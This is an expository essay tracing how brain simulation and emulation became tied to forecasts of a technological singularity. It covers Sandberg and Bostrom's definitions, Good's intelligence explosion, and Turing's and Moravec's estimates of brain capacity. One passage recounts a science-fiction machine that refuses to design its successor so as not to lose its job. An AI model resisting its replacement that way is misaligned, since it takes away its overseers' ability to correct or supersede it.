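# Brain simulation and the technological singularity: how the two ideas were joined

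## What brain simulation, emulation and the singularity mean

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange for humans to follow. Brain simulation is the attempt to reproduce some activity or behaviour of a brain in a computer model. Neuroscientists simulate brains for reasons unrelated to the singularity, such as testing ideas about memory or trying out treatments, and a person can predict a singularity without mentioning brains. Yet since the 1960s many of those who predicted one have based part of their argument on the brain. Popular writers often treat "simulation", "emulation" and "upload" as the same thing, and "singularity" has at least three meanings that are hard to reconcile.

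### Simulation and emulation

A brain works through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses along thin fibres. Neurons meet at synapses, junctions where a pulse in one cell makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a recent connectome of more than 166,000 neurons in an adult male fruit fly. A connectome shows which neurons connect but much less about the chemistry that makes a synapse strong or weak, so it provides only part of the data needed for a brain model.

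In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the workings of another program or machine. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some suitable level of description.

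Sandberg and Bostrom also defined simulation and emulation more strictly. Suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and rule F simulates the system if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model of a brain probably cannot meet this standard. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, which means that tiny differences at the start grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore proposed a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model does something the original might have done, and in practice nobody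 could tell the two apart.

An emulator of an old computer reproduces the bits in that computer's memory and ignores the currents in its wires, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Whole brain emulation depends on the brain having the same kind of separation, and so a "suitable level of description", somewhere between single atoms and the whole organ. Synapses might be such a level, if a simple rule for how each one changes could stand in for its detailed chemistry. If no such level exists, a model that leaves out the fine detail can still be a useful simulation, but it cannot be an emulation.

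*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and defines the terms more strictly. It counts a model as "whole brain" only if the model includes at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain. It also separates whether a model is an emulation from whether it is a good one, because a model can have the right kind of internal workings and still predict the brain's activity poorly.

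Their example is a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to determine the writer's brain state, because a vast number of different states could have led to the same pages.

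The example is a good one, but a single question could not settle the matter. A developer could train the language model to reply "I don't know" whenever the diary does not contain the answer, which would make its replies reasonable without making it any more like the writer's brain. People also misremember, and a faithful emulation would reproduce their errors. The two cases differ in what causes the answer, and behaviour gives evidence about that cause mainly when the questions go well beyond the model's training material.

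In September 2026, programmers connected models built on the new fruit fly connectome to video games and posted the results. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. In one, a virtual fly appeared to play a game of slicing blocks in time to music, but its maker said that the system had overlearned a single track, failed on others and made little use of what the fly "saw". This is another example of the diary problem, even though the model contains a real wiring diagram.

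### Uploads

An upload is an emulation of one particular person's brain, meant to carry on that person's memories and character. "Uploading" is also the informal name for whole brain emulation in general, but the narrower sense is useful because an emulation need not be of a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success for emulations includes both kinds. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of normal human behaviour and can learn as humans learn, without matching any known individual. An "individual" emulation has activity closer to that of one specific brain than to any other, and retains most of that brain's memories and skills. For an animal, the equivalent test is whether someone who knew the animal could recognise it.

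They placed two levels above these that no measurement obviously settles: whether the emulation has the same kind of conscious experiences as the original, and whether it is a continuation of the same person. They set both aside and concentrated on the lower levels. An economy or a laboratory might need only a worker with the right skills, but someone who hopes to survive death by uploading also needs the emulation to be the same person.

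### Three meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "singularity" a name for the arrival of superhuman minds, and other writers then extended it to other meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, most of which fall into three groups.

Accelerating change is the meaning of "singularity" most closely tied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he argues that technology grows exponentially because each advance helps to produce the next. He describes the singularity as the period when this growth becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and he expected it before the middle of the twenty-first century. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite and that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", but that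 people whose minds had stayed as they were would experience a break.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) himself used "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt it early, as "an opaque wall across the future". He held that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the event and that speed alone would not produce it. Without superhuman intelligence, he argued, people would get only a glut of technical riches.

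The third idea is the intelligence explosion, which the British statistician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. He argued that machines that surpass people at every intellectual task will also surpass them at designing machines, so each generation of machines can build a better one. This feedback loop does not require technology in general to have been speeding up beforehand, and the idea does not include a date.

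Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence (AI), sorted these ideas into three schools on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He argued that each school has a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support each other: change leads to faster change, minds better than human would make the future very strange, and such minds could improve themselves. The strong claims contradict each other. The first is that accelerating change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when machines will reach a given level. The second is that nobody can predict what a greater intelligence will do, which would make the curves useless beyond the point where one appears. The third is that an intelligence explosion would move progress from the speed of neurons to the speed of transistors, which would make the old curves too slow.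 Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. That forecast contradicts both the second and third claims.

The conflict is real, but it is sharpest between the pure forms of the two positions, which few of the people involved held. Kurzweil found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the horizon, and he too expected machines to redesign themselves. Vinge described both a wall and a runaway within a few paragraphs. The strong version of the horizon is also the easiest to doubt. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it did. That is true, but a weak player who couldn't predict the moves could still predict that Deep Blue would win.

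### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Behind the different meanings there is a mathematical question, which is whether growth merely gets faster or reaches infinity at a definite date. Let x stand for the level of technology, x0 for its level at the start and k for a constant. If x grows in proportion to itself, then

dx/dt = kx, which gives x(t) = x0·e^(kt).

This is exponential growth. It becomes enormous, but at every date it is finite. If x grows in proportion to its own square, then

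dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x0 / (1 − k·x0·t).

This is hyperbolic growth. The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0), where x becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a singularity. With x0 = 1 and k = 0.1 a year, both curves initially grow at 10 percent a year and look alike for a while.

| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
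| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

The difference lies in the doubling times. The exponential curve doubles about every seven years. The hyperbolic curve takes five years for its first doubling, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, with the interval halving each time. The infinite series of intervals adds up to ten years, so endless doublings fit into a decade.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked through a possible reason for technology to follow a square law. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a fixed number of humans do the research, knowledge grows at a steady rate and computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed. In the equations, computer speed then grows at a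 rate proportional to its own square and reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec admitted that his assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He then tried several weaker assumptions, and most of them still produced a singularity.

In a later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) set k and x0 to 1 and varied the exponent between 1 and 2. An exponent of 2 gives infinity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. Any exponent above 1, however slightly, gives infinity at a finite time. But growth can be faster than exponential and still remain finite at every date. For example, dx/dt = x(1 + log x) leads to a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

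The argument therefore depends on an exponent that nobody knows. In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil doubted that there was a good theoretical reason for an exponent above 1. Sandberg found that few people, if any, believe in literal infinity. An equation with a singularity usually stops applying before the date it gives. For example, several researchers fitted world population to a hyperbolic curve that would reach infinity, and the fit was good until about 1970, when actual growth fell below the curve. An intelligence explosion could likewise slow as it ran out of materials or ideas, but it could still leave people far behind before then.

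### Four uses of the brain

None of these definitions mentions a simulated brain. Writers bring in the brain when they need to explain how or when superhuman intelligence would arise, or what would then happen to people. They have used it in four ways, which require very different things from neuroscience.

One use of the brain is as a model for designing a thinking machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that the designers would need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both", and he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. This approach requires principles of how the brain works, which a machine can use without reproducing any brain.

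Forecasters have also used the brain as a measure of the computing power that human-level machines would need. They estimate how many operations a brain performs per second from a rough count of neurons, synapses and signals, then extend the trend in computer speed to predict when computers will match it. Vinge relied on this kind of reasoning when he called it probably foolish to expect human-level machines before hardware matched the brain. The estimate does not show how to write the program that the hardware would run.

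The brain is a possible source of software to fill that gap. Kurzweil expected scanning to reveal how each region of the brain works, so that engineers could recreate it. Sandberg and Bostrom considered copying one brain more literally, by recording its parts and connections and running them on a computer, with only a limited understanding of how the whole produces thought. Of the four uses, this literal copying is the only one that requires emulation in the strict sense, and it is by far the most demanding.

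The last use is to help people keep up with superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil predicted that humans would merge with their technology, with tiny machines in the brain's blood vessels extending its powers, so that this intelligence would still be partly human. Vinge thought that amplifying human minds through networks and interfaces was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Such interfaces don't require a model of the whole brain, but a person who hopes to keep up by becoming software would need to be uploaded.

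## Turing, von Neumann and Good: the brain as the model for a thinking machine

The idea of modelling a thinking machine on the brain is almost as old as the electronic computer. In November 1946 the British mathematician Alan Turing, who was designing an early computer called the ACE, wrote to the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that he was more interested in producing "models of the action of the brain" than in the practical uses of computing. Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, quotes the letter and compares the two men's work. Turing thought such models were possible because the ACE could in theory imitate any other machine if suitable instructions were stored in it, without any change to its design.

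Ashby wanted a device that would try out variations of behaviour and keep those that worked. Turing advised him to do his experiments on the ACE "instead of building a special machine". Ashby built one anyway, the homeostat, according to ashby.info, an online archive of his papers. When a change in its surroundings pushed one of its internal quantities past a limit, the homeostat switched at random to new settings until it was stable again. Ashby later wrote to Turing that he thought the ACE could imitate the homeostat, according to the letter's catalogue entry on Archives Hub.

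All later talk of running a brain on a computer rests on Turing's point that if a brain is a kind of machine, a program can model it. But his proof that one computer can imitate another applies to machines that move between distinct states, and he accepted that the nervous system is "certainly not" one of these. A small error about the size of an incoming nerve impulse can make a large difference to the outgoing one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered this objection with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but it could choose among likely answers with the right probabilities, and a questioner would not notice the difference. Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard for emulation, which requires only that a model's errors be smaller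 than the brain's own noise, relies on much the same reasoning.

### Turing's estimate of the brain's storage

Turing's 1950 paper is best known for the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 bits of storage would play the game well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

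Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He inclined to the lower values and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, with most of the rest used for visual memories. He would therefore be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he gave the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as 2 × 10^9 bits. Machines could already have been built with 10^7 bits in 1950, so storage had to grow a hundredfold. Speed was no obstacle, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

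That left the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job:

60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits.

That estimate assumed that the programmers threw nothing away, and Turing wanted a quicker method. He suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. The process would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could look for a change to fix it.

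The brain gave Turing a rough upper limit on storage and a reason to expect that teaching could replace most of the programming, but it did not give him his predicted date. The storage estimates he started from differed by a factor of 100,000, and he offered little support for preferring the low end. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. In a 1948 report he had designed networks of neuron-like parts, which he called unorganised machines, but he took little interest in publishing them. *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* records that Ashby and the other British pioneers of such networks never mentioned Turing's.

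Turing came closer to the later idea of an intelligence explosion when he compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance grows. He thought most human minds are "sub-critical" and produce on average less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made super-critical. He was describing a chain reaction of ideas within a single mind, and he did not extend it to machines that design other machines.

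### Von Neumann and the word "singularity"

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann has a place in the history of both ideas. *The Computer and the Brain*, the unfinished text of lectures he was too ill to give, was published in 1958, a year after his death. It compares neurons with the electronic components of the day. Neurons were much slower but also much smaller and more numerous, and he concluded that the brain does many things at once, while a computer works step by step. He also estimated the brain's memory at 2.8 × 10^20 bits, assuming that 10^10 nerve cells each take in about 14 bits a second and that the brain forgets nothing in a life of some 2 × 10^9 seconds. Such estimates could settle little, since his was 280,000 times the highest figure that Turing mentioned.

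Von Neumann's other contribution is a remark that he may never have written down. Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years, recalled it in his memorial article *John von Neumann* (1958). They had talked about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, written after von Neumann had died, as Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, though popular articles often print it as von Neumann's own. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter sent with the first draft, that he had written the article "in haste", so the exact wording is weak evidence of what von Neumann said. The phrase may even be a mathematicians' joke, since an "essential singularity" in mathematics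 is a point near which a function behaves extremely wildly.

Nothing in the two texts connects them. The book compares brains with computers and does not forecast runaway change. Ulam's sentence is about technology and the way people live, and it mentions neither brains nor intelligent machines. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* discusses von Neumann's work on computer design, then presents the remark as an example of his asking what computers might mean for humanity. The website adds that link itself, and Ulam's sentence would apply equally well to nuclear weapons.

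Von Neumann's own writing supports this broader reading. In *Can We Survive Technology*, a 1955 essay for Fortune magazine, he argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had run into a limit. Earlier technology had always had more territory to expand into, but the globe was now too small and too poorly organised. He came closest to discussing the brain in a passage on control, which he treated as a matter of communicating information "within an organism or mechanism". He called progress in that field explosive, but the crisis he described was political and geographical.

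### Good's machine that learns like a baby

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, distinguished two ways to design an intelligent machine in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture published by IBM. One is to imitate the brain's physiology to some extent. The other is to analyse activities that need intelligence, such as chess or proving theorems, and program a computer to do them. Most researchers had chosen programming, but Good saw a possible advantage in imitation because "it may be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it".

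Good listed fifteen facts about the brain and asked how much importance a designer should give to each, rather than proposing a complete copy. The facts included the number of neurons, the apparent randomness of their local connections, the ability to feel pain, the effects of drugs, and that people can be psychoanalysed. He expected an efficient machine to combine an ordinary computer with partly random networks. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, roughly the conscious ones, and the networks would do the rest.

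The same lecture contains an early version of the intelligence explosion. Once a machine is good enough, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", its owners can have it design a better one, and people can hand over all the problems of science and technology. Good thought this might lead to Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Like Turing, he used the image of a critical size, but applied it to the machine itself. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was nearly large enough, and then very good machines would soon appear. He valued work on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen that transition and give people time to adapt.

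Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) shows most clearly how brain-like networks could lead to an explosion. Programming alone might not be enough, he wrote, and machines might need "something of a biological structure resembling that of the brain". Teachers would train them like babies, first by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later also by talking to them. Good thought the main problem would come early, in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby and only the last million of them were in human form. A machine baby would cost many times more than the lizard, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, explain to it how it was built and have it design a successor that was larger and "far more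 economical". Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. His cost estimate is hard to read in scans of the original, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, transcribes it as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good said he had put the cost so high because the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches that receive signals. He added that he might have overestimated, since future electronic parts would run about a million times as fast as a neuron. He did not show how he got the cost from the number of neurons.

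### The subassembly theory

By 1965 Good had a theory of which features of the brain to imitate. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the next sentence, Good writes that designing one requires understanding more about "the human brain or human thought or both". He devoted much of the paper to neurons, although the first "or" allows for a designer who studies thinking and ignores them.

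Good started from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that excite one another in loops and so stay active together for a moment. In Good's version, an assembly lasts about half a second and suppresses other assemblies while active, which is why people have roughly one conscious thought at a time. A familiar word might have its own assembly. Learning changes the strength of synapses so that the same neurons fire together more readily in future.

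In Hebb's original theory, neurons only excite each other, so activity would spread until it filled the cortex and only one assembly could exist. Hebb's student P. M. Milner dealt with this problem by assuming that neurons inhibit their neighbours. Good preferred to add a central control deep in the brain, an idea he took from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. The control would damp the cortex when it was too active and stimulate it when it was too quiet.

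Good's main addition was the subassembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected groups within it stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They are too weak to produce a conscious thought, but they help determine which assembly fires next. Two ideas are associated to the extent that their assemblies share subassemblies.

Good used the example of reciting pi from memory, with one assembly for each of the ten digits. The digit 6 can't by itself bring up the right next digit, because different digits follow it in different places. But the last six digits together may be enough, as when 415926 leads to 5 near the start of pi. If every assembly leaves behind subassemblies that die out at different rates, then those still active at any moment record which digits came before and how long ago, and this record picks out the next digit.

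He also estimated how much of the cortex an assembly occupies, by comparing the brain to a library's punched cards. A librarian represents each subject by v holes, placed at random among the N positions on a card, and a card about m subjects carries the holes for all of them. Cards can carry the greatest variety of patterns when about half the positions have holes, so that

(1 − v/N)^m = 1/2, which gives v/N = 1 − 2^(−1/m).

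Good set m at 20, because about twenty questions are usually enough to identify something in the parlour game. This makes v/N about 0.034, so by analogy a single word would involve roughly a thirtieth of the neurons in the cortex, and each neuron would help to represent a great many words. Good called the result "not much better than a guess".

For an engineer, the theory's attraction was that a neural network with well-chosen settings might learn meanings from reward and punishment, as a child does, which would spare the engineer much of the work. One alternative was to invent a language in which every statement has a single standard form, but that required solving every problem about meaning in advance, and Good joked that it might take an ultraintelligent machine to do it. He had no test of whether a network could learn this way. He could not even show that one cortex has room for enough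 different assemblies, and he asked mathematicians for theorems on that question. The paper offered "no blueprint", and he hoped it would still contribute to psychology if the first ultraintelligent machine had no neural network.

### The case for parallel hardware

Good's most confident conclusion from the brain was that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at the same time. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, perhaps a million times the rate of a neuron. But he estimated that the cortex had five billion neurons. Even if each neuron did only as much per pulse as a computer does in one step, a machine that took one step at a time would be 5,000 times slower than the cortex. Each neuron also has thousands of synapses, which widens the gap.

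Good also drew on human memory to argue for a parallel machine. Neurons are too slow to search a lifetime's memories one by one, so recall must depend mainly on searching many at once. He found further support in an existing explanation of why some words are so much more common than others, which required the effort of finding the r-th most common word to grow roughly with the logarithm of r. A parallel search fits this, whereas in a word-by-word search the effort would grow in proportion to r. A serial machine would also need a long list of associations for each word, since a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million possible pairs.

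To make so many connections, Good suggested giving each artificial neuron a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and rewarding the machine would sharpen the tuning. But he saw a weakness in the case for parallelism. Because neurons are unreliable, the brain may perform many operations only to guard against its own errors. A machine made of reliable parts might need far fewer, so a count of the brain's operations could overstate what intelligence requires.

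### The price of a brain

Good considered the more literal approach too. With a hundred billion dollars, he wrote, it might be possible to simulate every neuron in a brain, "and of a whole man", at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. The division gives ten billion neurons:

$100,000,000,000 ÷ $10 = 10,000,000,000.

In 1959 Good had put the number of neurons at ten billion in the brain and a hundred billion in the whole nervous system. On those figures the money would pay for a brain, but "a whole man" would cost a trillion dollars. Later counts put the brain alone at about 86 billion neurons.

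Good did not think that anyone would pay. He measured value in units of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world another writer had estimated at no less than £100 billion. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although Good was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. He doubted that more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, would be available to build it. That was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, enough to buy 28 million artificial neurons, fewer than one for every 300 in the brain. Good therefore needed a theory of what to leave out. He thought that designers could use ingenuity in place of money, and that a well-designed machine of a billion components might do as well as a carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many.

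| Paper | Guess for the date | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | $100 million | A machine good enough to design a better one |
| 1962 | 1978 | About $500 million | A brain-like machine and the explosion that follows |
| 1965 | More likely than not before 2001 | $100 billion | Simulating every neuron of a brain |

B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because "it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could, "at double the cost", build one with ultraintelligence, which people cannot produce by having children.

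This answers Bowden only if the step from human to superhuman intelligence takes little extra effort, and Good gave little evidence that it does. In a note to his 1962 article, he had suggested that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, like an overgrown company or country, and that this might explain why geniuses are sometimes mad and why people in general are not much cleverer. He preferred other explanations, such as that a person with a much larger head would be top-heavy, a limit that does not apply to a machine.

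### The intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good stated the argument for an intelligence explosion in a few lines in 1965, leaving some of its steps unstated. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

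1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore far better than any person at designing machines.
4. People were able to design the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine can design one better than itself.
5. The new machine is also ultraintelligent, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each of its successors.
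6. Machine intelligence therefore grows explosively, far beyond that of people.

The first step is true by definition, the second is hard to deny, and the third follows from them. The later steps need more than Good supplied. A better design has to exist, and each round of improvement must not be so much harder than the last that the process fades out. Much of the later dispute is about whether that is so. The machine must also be willing to design its successor. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to do this because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead improve itself by gradually acquiring new equipment. He called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", with the condition that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

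None of the six steps mentions a brain. The central premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, holds equally for a machine made of artificial neurons, a conventional program or something nobody has thought of. The brain is relevant only to the assumption that someone can build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good used it as a source of design ideas, a guide to the amount of hardware needed and a basis for guessing the cost. His forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century depended partly on how good a guide the brain was, but his argument about what would happen next did not. He expected the brain to stop being the model after that, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

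Good wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women". He thought such a ceiling was unlikely, and that if there was one, it might last only until the specially bred geniuses set to work on it.

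## Moravec's comparison of brains and computers

Good used the number of neurons in a brain to guess what a thinking machine would cost. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to estimate when such a machine would become affordable. He took a part of the nervous system that programs could already imitate, counted the instructions those programs needed, and scaled that number up to the size of the whole brain. Then he extended the trend in the price of computing to find when that much computing power would be affordable.

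### Human vision and the PDP-10

In the 1970s Moravec was programming a vehicle to find its way past obstacles using a television camera. Each picture took several minutes to process, and he often had to run tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change to the program had helped. He blamed the computer, a PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories. In the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976, revised 1978) calculated how far the PDP-10 fell short of human vision.

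The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million points. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to such a picture, for example subtracting the average brightness around each point. The part of the cortex that handles sight is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation. Moravec therefore assumed that the brain applies a thousand of them to each picture, at ten pictures a second:

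1,000 operations × 10 pictures a second × 160 seconds = 1,600,000.

Moravec calculated that a PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced the figure to 100,000 because a program does not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

Moravec also used a more abstract measure, in which a machine that can move to any of N equally likely states in time t has a computing power of log₂N / t bits per second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each either fires or does not fire in a given millisecond, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. A PDP-10 reached at most 10^7, so the brain was again about a million times as powerful, or four million times by exact division. The two results agree less well than they seem to, because the first estimate covered only vision rather than the whole nervous system.

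In the late 1970s a thousand dollars bought a small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five. After those ten years, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million machines, and the hardware for human-level thought would be within reach.

### From the retina to the whole brain

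By the late 1980s Moravec had a better starting point. The retina, a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is among the best understood parts of the nervous system. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed layers of neurons that detect spots, edges and movement, and a million fibres carry the results to the brain about ten times a second. Programmers had spent twenty years getting computers to do similar things with television pictures. Each result took them at least 100 instructions, as Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, explained:

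1,000,000 results × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate for the retina, 10^9 instructions per second, was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. Scaling it up to the whole brain was much less secure. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because neurons in the retina are smaller than average. Moravec chose a "compromise factor" of 10,000, which gave 10^13 instructions per second for the whole brain. His only argument for 10,000 was that it lay between the other two numbers. Fifteen years later, in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled scaling by neuron count, but that alone would have given 10^12.

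Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, kept the figure for the retina and scaled by volume alone. In millions of instructions per second, or MIPS, the sum was

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Anders Sandberg objected to the use of volume in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a published exchange between Moravec and his readers. He pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, so equal volumes need not do equal amounts of computation. Moravec answered that two small neurons need about as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should have favoured as much computation per unit of volume as possible, whatever the number of cells. He conceded that the retina might still be unusual. It has to be thin and transparent,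 so it may have evolved to be tightly packed, in which case his figure for the brain was too high. Or the rest of the brain, free of that constraint, may have evolved better designs, in which case the figure was too low. He said he would have used a different structure if he had known one with equally convincing computer equivalents.

Moravec's one outside check on his estimate was the chess computer Deep Blue. It examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS he estimated for the brain. Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov were nearly equal in 1997, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency. A brain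 of 10^13 instructions per second would require an efficiency of a third, and one of 10^15 a three-hundredth, and neither is absurd. The comparison is slight evidence against scaling by neurons, since a brain of 10^12 instructions per second would have had less power than Deep Blue.

### Why the date moves so little

A hundredfold disagreement about the brain sounds fatal to a forecast, but it matters much less when computers improve exponentially. In 1989 Moravec found that the cost of computing had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century. At that rate, an estimate that is wrong by a factor f moves the date by

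20 × log₁₀(f) / 3 years.

For f = 100, this is about thirteen years. Scaling by neuron count would have put a brain's worth of computing in a personal computer in about 2022, scaling by the compromise factor in 2029, and scaling by volume in 2036.

By 1998 computers were improving faster. Moravec plotted 150 computers built since 1900 and found that a thousandfold improvement now took only ten years, so an error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would shift his forecast by half as much as before. He had raised that estimate tenfold since 1989, but the faster progress offset the increase, and he still expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He dismissed warnings that chips were near their limits, partly because engineers had published similar warnings in the 1970s and progress had then sped up.

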